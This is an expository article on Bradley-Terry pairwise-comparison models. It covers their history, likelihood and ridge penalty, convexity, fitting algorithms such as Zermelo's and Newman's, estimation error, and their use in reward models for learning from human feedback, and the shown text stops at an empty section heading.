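# Estimating latent utilities from pairwise comparisons: Bradley-Terry models, their error rates and their use in learning from human feedback

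## How comparisons are turned into utilities

The Bradley-Terry model uses many choices between pairs of items to estimate a number for each item. The difference between two items' numbers determines the odds that a person prefers one to the other. Each number is called a *latent utility*. "Utility" is the economist's word for how much someone wants something, and "latent" means that it is inferred from choices rather than observed directly. Food scientists use the model for taste tests, and AI developers use it to train language models on human preferences. Chess federations rate players with a close relative of it. How reliable the numbers are depends on how many comparisons people made, which pairs they compared, and the shape of the function that a computer minimises to estimate them.

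### Why people compare instead of scoring

People asked to rate an image from 0 to 100 use the scale differently. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), raters need careful training before they share a scale, and even then one person's scale can shift from day to day. In *Paired Comparisons*, Ralph Bradley (1982) gives another reason to compare items instead of scoring them, drawn from the taste tests that led him to the subject. Flavours have no natural unit, and a taster's senses tire, so it helps to serve few samples at a time.

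In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) report seven experiments that directly tested comparing against scoring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigned either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors the same way in both groups. The people who compared made fewer errors in all seven tasks. Their error rate for the areas of circles was 6%, against 18% for the people who entered numbers, and for distances between cities it was 17% against 46%. The gap was only 29% against 31% for product taglines, where no right answer existed and "error" meant disagreement. The people who compared also finished sooner, probably in part because they gave one answer per pair while the others typed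 two numbers.

Somewhat surprisingly, two scores can contain less information than a direct comparison, even though anyone who has both scores can see which is higher. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because people do not compare two things by first scoring each one in their heads.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. Each one yields a single bit of information, and ten items make 45 pairs. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, recommends ratings when there are more than three conditions to test. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published findings favor comparisons, but notes that ratings are far more abundant. In its simulations, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons focused on those items.

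### The model, its rival and where they came from

Give item i the utility u_i. The Bradley-Terry model then sets

P(i preferred to j) = s(u_i − u_j), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function s is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two items with equal utilities each win half the time. A utility gap of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Many authors write the same model with positive strengths p_i = e^(u_i), and the probability becomes p_i/(p_i + p_j). The utility gap is the logarithm of the odds, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, then under the model they choose A over C at 6 to 1. Real preferences sometimes violate this strong assumption.

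An older model from psychology gives nearly the same result. People who compare handwriting samples or lifted weights sometimes judge the same pair differently on different occasions. To explain this, Louis Thurstone supposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that each look at an item produces a momentary impression, which fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the impressions of different items vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The probability that i beats j is then Φ((u_i − u_j)/(σ√2)), where u_i and u_j are the items' typical values and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

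The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves barely differ once their units match. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.85 in Bradley-Terry utilities and to 0.52 standard deviations of the comparison noise in Thurstone's model. A 90% win rate corresponds to 2.20 and 1.28, respectively. The ratio between the two gaps is nearly constant, at about 1.6 and 1.7. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, and he preferred Bradley-Terry because it had more extensions.

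Several people invented the logistic version independently. The first was the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rank players in chess tournaments that broke off early. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (1928, often cited as 1929; English translation 2001) explains that counting wins fails as a ranking when some players have played more games than others. Zermelo proposed choosing the strengths that make the actual results most probable, and he tried this on the New York tournament of 1924. The field then lay mostly dormant for 25 years, according to the statistician Mark Glickman in *Introductory note to 1928*. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952 without citing Zermelo. In one of their examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the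 World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, also go back to this formula.

In 1959 Duncan Luce gave a justification for the Bradley-Terry formula. His *choice axiom* holds that removing an option from a menu does not change the relative odds of the remaining options. Someone who picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% should still pick A over B at 2 to 1 once C is gone. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives a short proof that choice probabilities obey the axiom only if each option has a fixed positive strength and is chosen in proportion to it. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which is therefore also called Bradley-Terry-Luce. The paper also shows that replacing the normal noise in Thurstone's model with noise from an extreme-value distribution, which is lopsided, gives exactly the logistic formula.

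### The likelihood and the loss

Suppose people make n comparisons among d items. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is a product of n terms, one for each comparison, of the form s(u_winner − u_loser). The *maximum likelihood estimate* û is the list of utilities that makes this product as large as possible. Long products are awkward to handle, so in practice one takes the logarithm and flips the sign, which turns the task into minimising a sum:

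loss(u) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(u_winner − u_loser))), summed over the n comparisons.

Each comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two items have equal estimated utilities, 0.13 if the winner's utility is 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, so a computer can find its minimum reliably.

The formula depends only on differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The data therefore cannot determine the utilities' absolute level. A high utility means that an option is better than the others in the dataset, but all of them could still be bad. To get a single answer, people set the level by convention, usually by making the utilities sum to zero.

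### Three items and thirty comparisons

Take items A, B and C, with ten comparisons for each pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 9 times. That gives A 16 wins, B 10 and C 4. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to u_A to zero produces a condition with a plain meaning. The number of wins A had must equal the number the fitted model predicts:

16 = 10 s(u_A − u_B) + 10 s(u_A − u_C).

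B and C have equations of the same kind. A's record is the mirror image of C's, so u_B = 0 and u_C = −u_A. Writing a for u_A leaves

16 = 10 s(a) + 10 s(2a).

The right-hand side is 15.7 at a = 0.9 and 16.1 at a = 1, and the two sides are equal at a ≈ 0.97. The fitted utilities are about +0.97, 0 and −0.97.

The fitted utilities do not reproduce the observed win rates exactly. A beat B 70% of the time, and B beat C 70% of the time, which are odds of 7 to 3. The model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time, but A beat C 90% of the time. Two independent utility gaps cannot match all three win rates, so the fit gives 72.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 87.5% for A over C.

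The equations also show that, for a given number of comparisons between each pair, the utilities depend only on each item's total wins. If A had beaten B 8 times, B had beaten C 8 times and A had beaten C 8 times, the totals would still be 16, 10 and 4, and the utilities would be the same. Yet A would then do no better against C, the weakest item, than against B, whereas the model predicts that it would do better against C. The utilities alone don't show this mismatch, so it is worth comparing the predicted win rates with the actual ones, as Bradley does with a chi-square test.

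### The comparison graph

The choice of pairs matters as well as people's answers. The *comparison graph* has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone compared, labelled with the number of times they were compared. In the example, it is a triangle with corners A, B and C and a 10 on every side.

A taste test that Bradley analyses, with four versions of one product and 372 judgements, gives a less regular graph. Tasters compared versions 1 and 2 with each other 140 times, and compared each of them with version 3 and with version 4 between 54 and 63 times. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, so no line joins them. The fitted strengths (0.229 for version 3, 0.143 for version 4) still imply that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time, because both were compared with versions 1 and 2. Such indirect estimates require a connected graph, in which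 a path of lines links every item to every other. If the graph is in two pieces, one can raise all the utilities in one piece by the same amount without changing the loss, so the data can't place the pieces relative to each other.

The *graph Laplacian*, L, puts the picture into a matrix. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. A comparison of i with j contributes the matrix (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)^T, and L is the average of these contributions over all n comparisons. This is the definition that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use in their theory of how accurate the utilities can be. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons in which an item took part, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share that went to that pair. For the triangle:

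| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| C | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Multiplying L by n = 30 converts its entries to counts, so nL has 20 on the diagonal and −10 elsewhere. For any vector v, v^T L v is the average of (v_i − v_j)² over the comparisons. When the graph is connected, this average is zero only if all entries of v are equal. Adding such a v to the utilities shifts them all by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged.

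### The ridge penalty

Even when the comparison graph is connected, the maximum likelihood estimate may not be finite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which player A beats player B in all five games. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their utilities grows, so the estimated gap is infinite and the predicted chance of a B win is zero, which five games cannot justify. In general, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford (1957) gave this condition, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

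The standard remedy is to add a *ridge penalty*, (c/2) Σ u_i², to the loss, which discourages large utilities. With c = 1, the five-game winner gets a finite lead and a predicted 84% chance of winning the next game. The penalty also fixes the overall level of the utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the fit to the data, so the loss is minimized where the penalty is smallest, which is when the utilities sum to zero.

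For the three items, the penalty adds c times u_A to the equation for A. With c = 1 this becomes

16 = 10 s(a) + 10 s(2a) + a,

and the solution drops to a ≈ 0.80. The utilities shrink from +0.97, 0 and −0.97 to about +0.80, 0 and −0.80.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted, no penalty | Fitted, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 72.5% | 69% |
| B over C | 70% | 72.5% | 69% |
| A over C | 90% | 87.5% | 83% |

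The same calculation has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each utility is drawn independently from a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/c. The logarithm of each prior density is −(c/2)u_i² plus a constant. Adding these terms to the log-likelihood and flipping the sign gives the penalised loss, up to a constant, so the penalised fit gives the most probable utilities under this prior. Setting c = 1 means expecting about two thirds of items to lie within 1 of the average. An item that nobody has compared stays at zero. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove that with such a prior there is exactly one best list of utilities for a wide family of comparison models, including some in which people answer on a continuous scale.

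Glickman gives a more intuitive interpretation of the size of c, in which every real item has a few wins and an equal number of losses against a phantom player with utility fixed at zero. For utilities near zero, this acts almost exactly like a ridge penalty, and c = 1 corresponds to two phantom wins and two phantom losses per item. In the example, that adds 4 invented results to the 20 real ones for each item, and the phantom version also gives utilities of about ±0.80. The penalty fades as data accumulate because the number of phantom results stays fixed. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the same win rates and c = 1, A's utility would be 0.97. This holds when the loss is a sum over comparisons. Some papers use an average, which makes the same c a much heavier penalty. To choose c, one can fit the model on part of the data with several values and keep the one that best predicts the rest.

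### Reward models

In everything so far each item has its own utility. That cannot work when the items are responses from a language model, because nearly every response is new. Developers therefore replace the list of utilities with a function r(x, y), usually a neural network, that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number. This is a *reward model*, and its output is the *reward*. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and training adjusts the network's weights to minimise

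loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))).

A reward model uses the earlier formula with a neural network's output in place of u. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into a single score. Because the same weights are used for every response, the network can score responses that nobody has compared. The shift problem is larger here. Each comparison concerns a single prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. The comparisons alone therefore do not establish that a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another.

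The reward model then replaces the human judges while the language model trains, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the basic version, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and fit the reward model to those comparisons. The language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model was fitted to only a limited range of responses. ChatGPT was trained with this technique before its release. Lambert now describes it as one of several training stages, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is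 the main method in the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

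## The shape of the loss and its gradient

In the three-item example, the equation 16 = 10 s(a) + 10 s(2a) came from setting a derivative of the loss to zero. The derivative is just as simple away from the minimum, and how quickly it changes there determines whether a finite answer exists and how long a computer takes to find it.

### The gradient

Take one comparison between items i and j, and write t for the gap u_i − u_j. If i wins, the comparison adds log(1 + e^(−t)) to the loss, and the derivative of this term with respect to u_i is s(t) − 1. If i loses, the term is log(1 + e^t) and its derivative is s(t). Either way, the derivative is the predicted chance that i wins minus the actual result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Adding up all of i's comparisons, and including the ridge penalty, gives

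gradient for item i = expected wins − observed wins + c·u_i.

With all three utilities at zero and no penalty, each item has 10 expected wins in its 20 comparisons. A won 16, B won 10 and C won 4, so the gradient is (−6, 0, +6). Moving downhill, against the gradient, raises A's utility and lowers C's. With a penalty, expected and observed wins don't match exactly at the minimum. When c = 1, A's fitted utility is 0.80 and it has 15.2 expected wins, 0.80 fewer than it actually won.

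Excluding the penalty term, the entries of the gradient sum to zero, because each comparison has one winner and the two items' predicted chances of winning add up to one. If the utilities sum to zero at the start, gradient descent therefore keeps their sum at zero.

### The Hessian

Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The slope of the logistic function is s'(t) = s(t)(1 − s(t)). If n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, the Hessian is

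H(u) = Σ n_ij s'(u_i − u_j)(e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)^T + cI,

where the sum runs over pairs of items and I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, this is a graph Laplacian in which the weight of each edge is the number of comparisons times the slope s' at that pair's gap.

At given utilities, the Hessian depends on which pairs people compared, not on which items won. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that it therefore equals the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about unknown parameters. The factor s(1 − s) is the variance of an answer that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so a comparison with a predictable answer adds little curvature.

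| Utility gap | Chance that the better item wins | Slope s' | Comparisons needed to match one between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

In the three-item example, every edge has weight 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 when the utilities are all zero. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures of the loss along particular directions, are 0, 7.5 and 7.5. The zero corresponds to raising all three utilities equally. At the fitted utilities of about +0.97, 0 and −0.97, the edges A–B and B–C have weight 1.99, and A–C, which has the widest gap, has weight 1.10. The curvature in the direction that moves A and C apart falls from 7.5 to about 4.2, while the curvature in the direction that moves B against the other two falls only to about 6.0. The data are therefore least informative about the gap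 between the best and worst items.

### Convexity and monotone gradients

For any vector v,

v^T H(u) v = Σ n_ij s'(u_i − u_j)(v_i − v_j)² + c Σ v_i².

Every term is zero or positive, so the loss never curves downwards in any direction, which proves that it is convex.

A second proof uses only the gradient. Write g(u) for the gradient at u. For any two lists of utilities u and v,

(g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) = Σ [s(u_i − u_j) − s(v_i − v_j)] [(u_i − u_j) − (v_i − v_j)] + c|u − v|²,

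where the sum runs over the n comparisons. Because s is an increasing function, the two square brackets never have opposite signs, so the total cannot be negative. A map with this property is *monotone*, which extends the idea of an increasing function to many variables. It is a different property from score monotonicity, which concerns what happens to an item's fitted utility when an answer changes in its favour.

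The results of the two proofs are equivalent, because a differentiable function f is convex exactly when its gradient g is monotone. If f is convex, its graph lies on or above each of its tangents, so f(v) ≥ f(u) + g(u)·(v − u) and f(u) ≥ f(v) + g(v)·(u − v). Adding these inequalities gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≥ 0, so g is monotone. Conversely, if g is monotone, the slope of f along the straight line from u to v never drops below its starting value, g(u)·(v − u). The total rise, f(v) − f(u), is therefore at least g(u)·(v − u), which is the tangent inequality, so f is convex.

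Strong convexity needs only a small addition. A function f is m-strongly convex if f(u) − (m/2)|u|² is still convex, meaning that f curves at least as much as a bowl of curvature m. The gradient of that difference is g(u) − mu, and by the result above, f is m-strongly convex exactly when this map is monotone. Written out, the condition is

(g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≥ m|u − v|²,

which is the definition of a strongly monotone gradient map. A ridge penalty guarantees m = c or better everywhere, whatever the data, because the rest of the sum cannot be negative.

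### How large the constants are

Without a penalty, strong monotonicity can hold only among utilities with a fixed sum, since raising every item together leaves the loss unchanged. Even there, it holds only on a bounded region. Let λ_2 be the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of L. If no gap between two items exceeds R, then

n λ_2 s'(R) ≤ curvature ≤ n λ_max / 4.

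Replacing every edge's slope with the smallest value the region allows gives the lower bound, and replacing it with 1/4 gives the upper bound. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) uses the same two constants, with each utility confined between −ω and ω so that R = 2ω.

For the triangle, nλ_2 = 30. With R = 1.94, the range of the fitted utilities, the lower bound is 3.3. This is below the true value of 4.2 because only one of the three pairs has a gap as wide as R. With R = 10 the bound falls to 0.0014, so no positive constant is a valid lower bound for all utilities.

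A penalty of c adds c to every curvature. With c = 1, the curvatures at the fitted utilities are about 5.9 and 7.4, and exactly 1 in the direction that raises all the items together. Far from the utilities that fit the data well, the logistic loss adds little curvature, but the total never falls below 1. This minimum curvature also appears in bounds on estimation error, because noisy answers shift the lowest point of the loss less when the curvature is higher.

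Glickman's phantom player keeps the estimates finite but provides no such floor, because it contributes ordinary logistic terms, whose curvature shrinks toward zero as u_i moves away from 0. With two phantom wins and two phantom losses per item, the added curvature is 4s'(u_i), which matches a ridge penalty with c = 1 at u_i = 0 but falls to 0.42 at u_i = 2 and 0.027 at u_i = 5.

### When the minimum is infinitely far away

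A convex function need not have a lowest point, as in the example of the player with five wins out of five. Ford's condition guarantees one. It requires that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. The three-item data meet this condition because A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A once.

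*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why the condition is necessary even when the comparison graph is connected. If one group won all its comparisons against the rest, doubling the strength of everyone in that group, which adds 0.69 to each of their utilities, always makes the observed results more probable. The doubling can be repeated without limit, so no set of utilities fits the results best.

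Ford's condition is also sufficient for a minimum to exist. In any direction that changes the items' utilities by different amounts, the items can be split into a group that rises faster and a group that rises more slowly. By Ford's condition, an item in the slower group beat one in the faster group at least once. Moving further in that direction drives the probability of that result towards zero, so its term in the loss grows without limit. No other term can fall below zero, so the loss eventually rises in every such direction and a minimum exists. The minimum is unique up to a common shift because the comparison graph is connected and the slope s' is never zero.

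Suppose that in the example A had won all 20 of its comparisons, while B still beat C 7 times out of 10. Without a penalty, the gradient for A is its expected wins minus 20, which is negative at any finite utilities, so a downhill search raises u_A forever. With a penalty, the search stops where c·u_A equals A's expected number of losses under the model.

| Penalty c | A | B | C | Predicted chance that A beats B |
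|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | −0.51 | −1.12 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | −1.03 | −1.84 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 4.17 | −1.66 | −2.51 | 99.7% |

Each tenfold cut in the penalty c raises A's estimated utility by about 1.3. The data show that A is the best item, but the size of its estimated lead depends almost entirely on c. Anyone who reports the utility of an undefeated item should therefore report the penalty too.

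According to Glickman, such records occur in sports with incomplete schedules, preference studies with few comparisons, and online rankings that new items keep entering. Bong and Rinaldo show how to bound the risk before collecting results. If the smallest non-zero curvature of the unpenalised loss at the true utilities is at least 2 log d, the probability that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√d. With 10,000 items, a curvature of about 18.4 keeps the risk to at most 2%. This curvature depends on the true utilities, so one has to guess how far apart the items are, and a wider spread requires more comparisons.

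### Graded answers

People can often say how strongly they prefer one item, for instance by moving a slider. Fageot and colleagues extend the model to such answers with what they call the *Generalized Bradley-Terry* family. A user of the family chooses a *root law* f, which is the probability distribution of answers when the two items are equally good. It should be symmetric around zero, since neither item then has an advantage. Let r be the answer, positive if it favours i, and let t = u_i − u_j as before. The model tilts the root law towards the better item:

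probability of r, given the gap t, is proportional to f(r) e^(rt).

Dividing f(r)e^(rt) by its total over all possible answers gives a probability. The logarithm of that total is Φ(t) = log E[e^(rt)], where E is the average under the root law. Statisticians call Φ the *cumulant-generating function* of f, and the model requires it to be finite for every t. One comparison adds Φ(t) − rt to the loss, up to a constant that does not depend on the utilities.

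The first derivative of Φ is

Φ'(t) = E[r e^(rt)] / E[e^(rt)],

which is the average answer under the tilted distribution. The gradient is therefore expected answer minus observed answer, just as it was expected wins minus observed wins. Differentiating this fraction with the quotient rule gives

Φ''(t) = E[r² e^(rt)] / E[e^(rt)] − (Φ'(t))².

The right-hand side is the average squared answer minus the square of the average answer, which is the variance of the answer. This variance is positive unless the answer is always the same, so Φ is strictly convex for every root law that allows at least two answers. The earlier Hessian formula still holds with Φ'' in place of s', and a ridge penalty still guarantees m ≥ c.

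The choice of root law changes how the curvature behaves at wide gaps.

| Root law | Φ(t) | Expected answer | Φ'' at t = 0 | at t = 2 | at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: +1 or −1, equally likely | log cosh t | tanh t | 1 | 0.071 | 0.00018 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | log(sinh t / t) | coth t − 1/t | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.040 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | t²/2 | t | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each root law sets its own scale for the utilities, so the table is better read along rows than down columns. For binary answers, the curvature falls exponentially with the gap t. For uniform answers it falls only like 1/t², because a slider answer of 0.8 rather than 0.9 still gives information about a wide gap, whereas a binary choice would be the same in both cases. The Gaussian law has constant curvature, and fitting it is ordinary least squares. On a connected graph, with the sum of the utilities fixed, its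 gradient is strongly monotone without any penalty, and a finite fit always exists. But Gaussian answers are unbounded, so a single absurd answer can move the utilities arbitrarily far.

The binary model's estimates can be infinite because the expected answer approaches +1 as t grows but never reaches it, while every observed answer is exactly +1 or −1. Under the uniform law, an answer of 0.8 matches a finite gap, but an answer at either end of the scale does not. If such an answer is the only one linking two groups of items, the unpenalised loss keeps falling as the gap between the groups grows. This matters on Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos on a scale of 21 evenly spaced answers. According to Fageot and colleagues, Tournesol uses the uniform law to turn these answers into scores. It relies on a Gaussian prior, equivalent to a ridge penalty, to keep the scores finite.

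Scores in different papers can differ by a factor of two because of how the answers are coded. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the probability that i wins is e^t/(e^t + e^(−t)), which equals s(2t), not s(t). Fageot and colleagues equate this with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but the scores from this coding are half the usual ones. A gap of 1 therefore corresponds to an 88% chance of winning instead of 73%. A penalty with c = 1 on the halved scores has the same effect as one with c = 0.25 on the usual scale. Coding the answers as +1/2 and −1/2 recovers the standard model exactly.

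### How fast a computer finds the minimum

*Gradient descent* is the simplest search method. It starts from some list of utilities, computes the gradient, moves the utilities a step in the opposite direction and repeats. Each pass adds to u_i a fixed step size times (observed wins − expected wins − c·u_i).

Suppose the curvature of the loss always lies between m and M, and each gradient step has size 1/M. The gradient is zero at the minimum û, so the gradient at the current utilities u equals the average Hessian along the line between them times u − û. A step therefore changes the error from u − û to (I − average Hessian/M)(u − û). The eigenvalues of that matrix lie between 0 and 1 − m/M, so each step multiplies the size of the error by at most 1 − m/M. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most about 7 × M/m steps, where the ratio M/m is called the *condition number*.

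The comparison graph has a large effect on M/m. With 100 items of nearly equal utility and 4,950 comparisons, M/m is close to 1 if people compare every pair once, because the curvature is nearly the same in all directions that keep the sum fixed. If the items are arranged in a row and people compare only neighbours, 50 times per pair, M/m is about 4,000. Information about the two ends of the row has to pass through every item in between, and gradient descent moves it one link per pass. Adding a ridge penalty with c = 1 cuts the ratio to about 50, though partly by changing the answer.

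The traditional alternative is Zermelo's algorithm, which works with strengths p_i = e^(u_i) and repeats the update

new p_i = (wins of i) / Σ_j [n_ij / (p_i + p_j)].

Hunter shows that this is a *minorise-maximise* (MM) algorithm. Each step constructs a function that equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. This function has a separate term for each item, so a short formula gives its maximum. The strengths at that maximum have a likelihood at least as high as the current ones. If Ford's condition holds, repeating the step leads to the unique best strengths from any starting point.

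The MM update adds log(observed wins / expected wins) to u_i, which can be seen by multiplying the update's numerator and denominator by p_i. When observed and expected wins are close, this amount is roughly their difference divided by the expected wins. MM is thus similar to gradient descent with a separate step size for each item, smaller for items with many wins.

Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, prove that MM for maximum likelihood converges at the same rate as gradient descent with the best fixed step size, up to a constant factor. When the utilities stay within fixed limits, the number of passes either method needs grows with the largest number of comparisons any item has, divided by the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by its number of comparisons.

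They also found that convergence can become arbitrarily slow with a weak prior, even though the estimate barely differs from the maximum likelihood one. Their prior was a Gamma distribution on the strengths instead of a ridge penalty. The comparisons contain no information about the overall level of the strengths, so only the prior determines it, and a weak prior corrects it slowly. *Accelerated MM Algorithms*, by the same researchers, fixes this by rescaling all the strengths after each pass. With a ridge penalty, gradient descent avoids the slowdown if it starts from zero, because the utilities then already have the right sum and keep it.

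A small rearrangement of Zermelo's update works much better in practice. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2023) proposes

new p_i = Σ_j [w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (p_i + p_j)],

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j. It has the same solution as Zermelo's version, and Newman found it more than a hundred times faster in some cases. If an item has never lost, the denominator is zero and the update reaches the correct answer, infinity, in one step. Zermelo's update would need infinitely many.

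This is the gap between A and C after each pass in the three-item example, with all utilities starting at zero. The gap at the minimum is 1.94. Gradient descent uses a step size of 1/7.5, and the other two methods update A, B and C in turn.

| Pass | Gradient descent | Zermelo (MM) | Newman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.94 |

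In theory, each pass of gradient descent near the minimum multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2/7.5 = 0.44, and the first column roughly matches this.

Newman's method needs to update the items in turn. Suppose there are only two items and one won 7 of 10 comparisons, so the ratio of their strengths should be 7/3, or 2.33. If the strengths start equal, updating both simultaneously makes the ratio alternate between 5.44 and 1 forever, while updating one and then the other gives 2.33 after a single pass. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) analyse the general case in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*. They prove that Newman's method with simultaneous updates can fail to converge, and they attribute the method's speed more to the sequential updates than to the formula.

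Fang and colleagues compared all three methods on four datasets, and Newman's method needed the fewest passes every time. Gradient descent was competitive on simulated comparisons among 1,000 items, where the ratio in Vojnovic and colleagues' theory was only 3.4. It was much slower than Zermelo's algorithm on the three real datasets, where the ratio was 18 for dominance contests among monkeys, 157 for professional tennis and 326 for students' answers to algebra questions. The gap was widest for the tennis and algebra data. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows a constant factor between the methods and describes worst cases. Some tennis players and algebra questions appear in far more comparisons than others, and a single step size small enough for the item compared most often is far too small for the rest.

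For a few dozen items, the choice of algorithm hardly matters, though Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian to choose each step, is usually the fastest, according to Newman. Its time per pass grows with the cube of the number of items, while that of the simpler methods grows only with the number of compared pairs. When results arrive one at a time, one can also take a gradient step after each. Elo's chess ratings work this way. After a game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one.

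## From curvature to estimation error

A computer can find the minimizer of the loss, û, to any precision, but û differs from the true utilities, u*, because people's answers are partly random and a different batch would give a different û. The distance between û and u* depends on how noisy the answers are and how sharply the loss curves. To calculate it, suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that û and u* each sum to zero.

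### Noise divided by curvature

Without a penalty, the gradient at the minimum is zero, so g(û) = 0. Let m be a curvature constant that holds between û and u*. Strong monotonicity then gives

m|û − u*|² ≤ (g(û) − g(u*))·(û − u*) = −g(u*)·(û − u*) ≤ |g(u*)| |û − u*|.

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Dividing by m|û − u*| leaves

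|û − u*| ≤ |g(u*)| / m.

Each entry of the gradient is an item's expected wins minus its observed wins, so at the true utilities it consists entirely of luck.

Each comparison adds a random amount to one item's entry in g(u*) and subtracts the same amount from the other's. This amount has mean zero and variance s'(t), where t is the true gap between the two items. When the answers are independent, the cross terms between different comparisons average to zero, so the expected value of |g(u*)|² is twice the sum of the variances. This is at most n/2 because s' never exceeds 1/4. The noise therefore grows like √n while the curvature grows like n, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on the error.

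### How a penalty trades noise for bias

With a ridge penalty, the minimum satisfies g(û) + cû = 0 and the curvature constant rises to m + c. The same steps give

|û − u*| ≤ |g(u*) + cu*| / (m + c) ≤ (|g(u*)| + c|u*|) / (m + c).

The noise term, |g(u*)|/(m + c), shrinks as c grows. The bias term, c|u*|/(m + c), rises from zero toward |u*|, the error from setting every utility to zero.

This bound can't be used to choose c. As c increases, it moves steadily from |g(u*)|/m towards |u*|, so it always favours either no penalty or an infinite one. Averaging the squared error solves this. Because g(u*) is zero on average, its cross term with cu* disappears, and if V is the expected value of |g(u*)|²,

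average of |û − u*|² ≤ (V + c²|u*|²) / (m + c)².

The right-hand side is smallest at c = V/(m|u*|²). If the curvature is the same in every direction, V equals (d − 1)m and the best c is (d − 1)/|u*|². This is 1 divided by the variance of the true utilities, which is also the c that corresponds to a Gaussian prior with that variance.

A penalty of about the right size helps most when data are scarce. Suppose 20 items have true utilities equally spaced from −1 to 1, which makes the best c about 2.6. If people compare every pair once, the curvature averages about 4.2. If we treat the curvature as equal in all directions, the penalty cuts the root-mean-square error per item from about 0.47 to 0.37. With ten comparisons per pair, it cuts the error only from 0.150 to 0.146.

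### Poorly connected graphs

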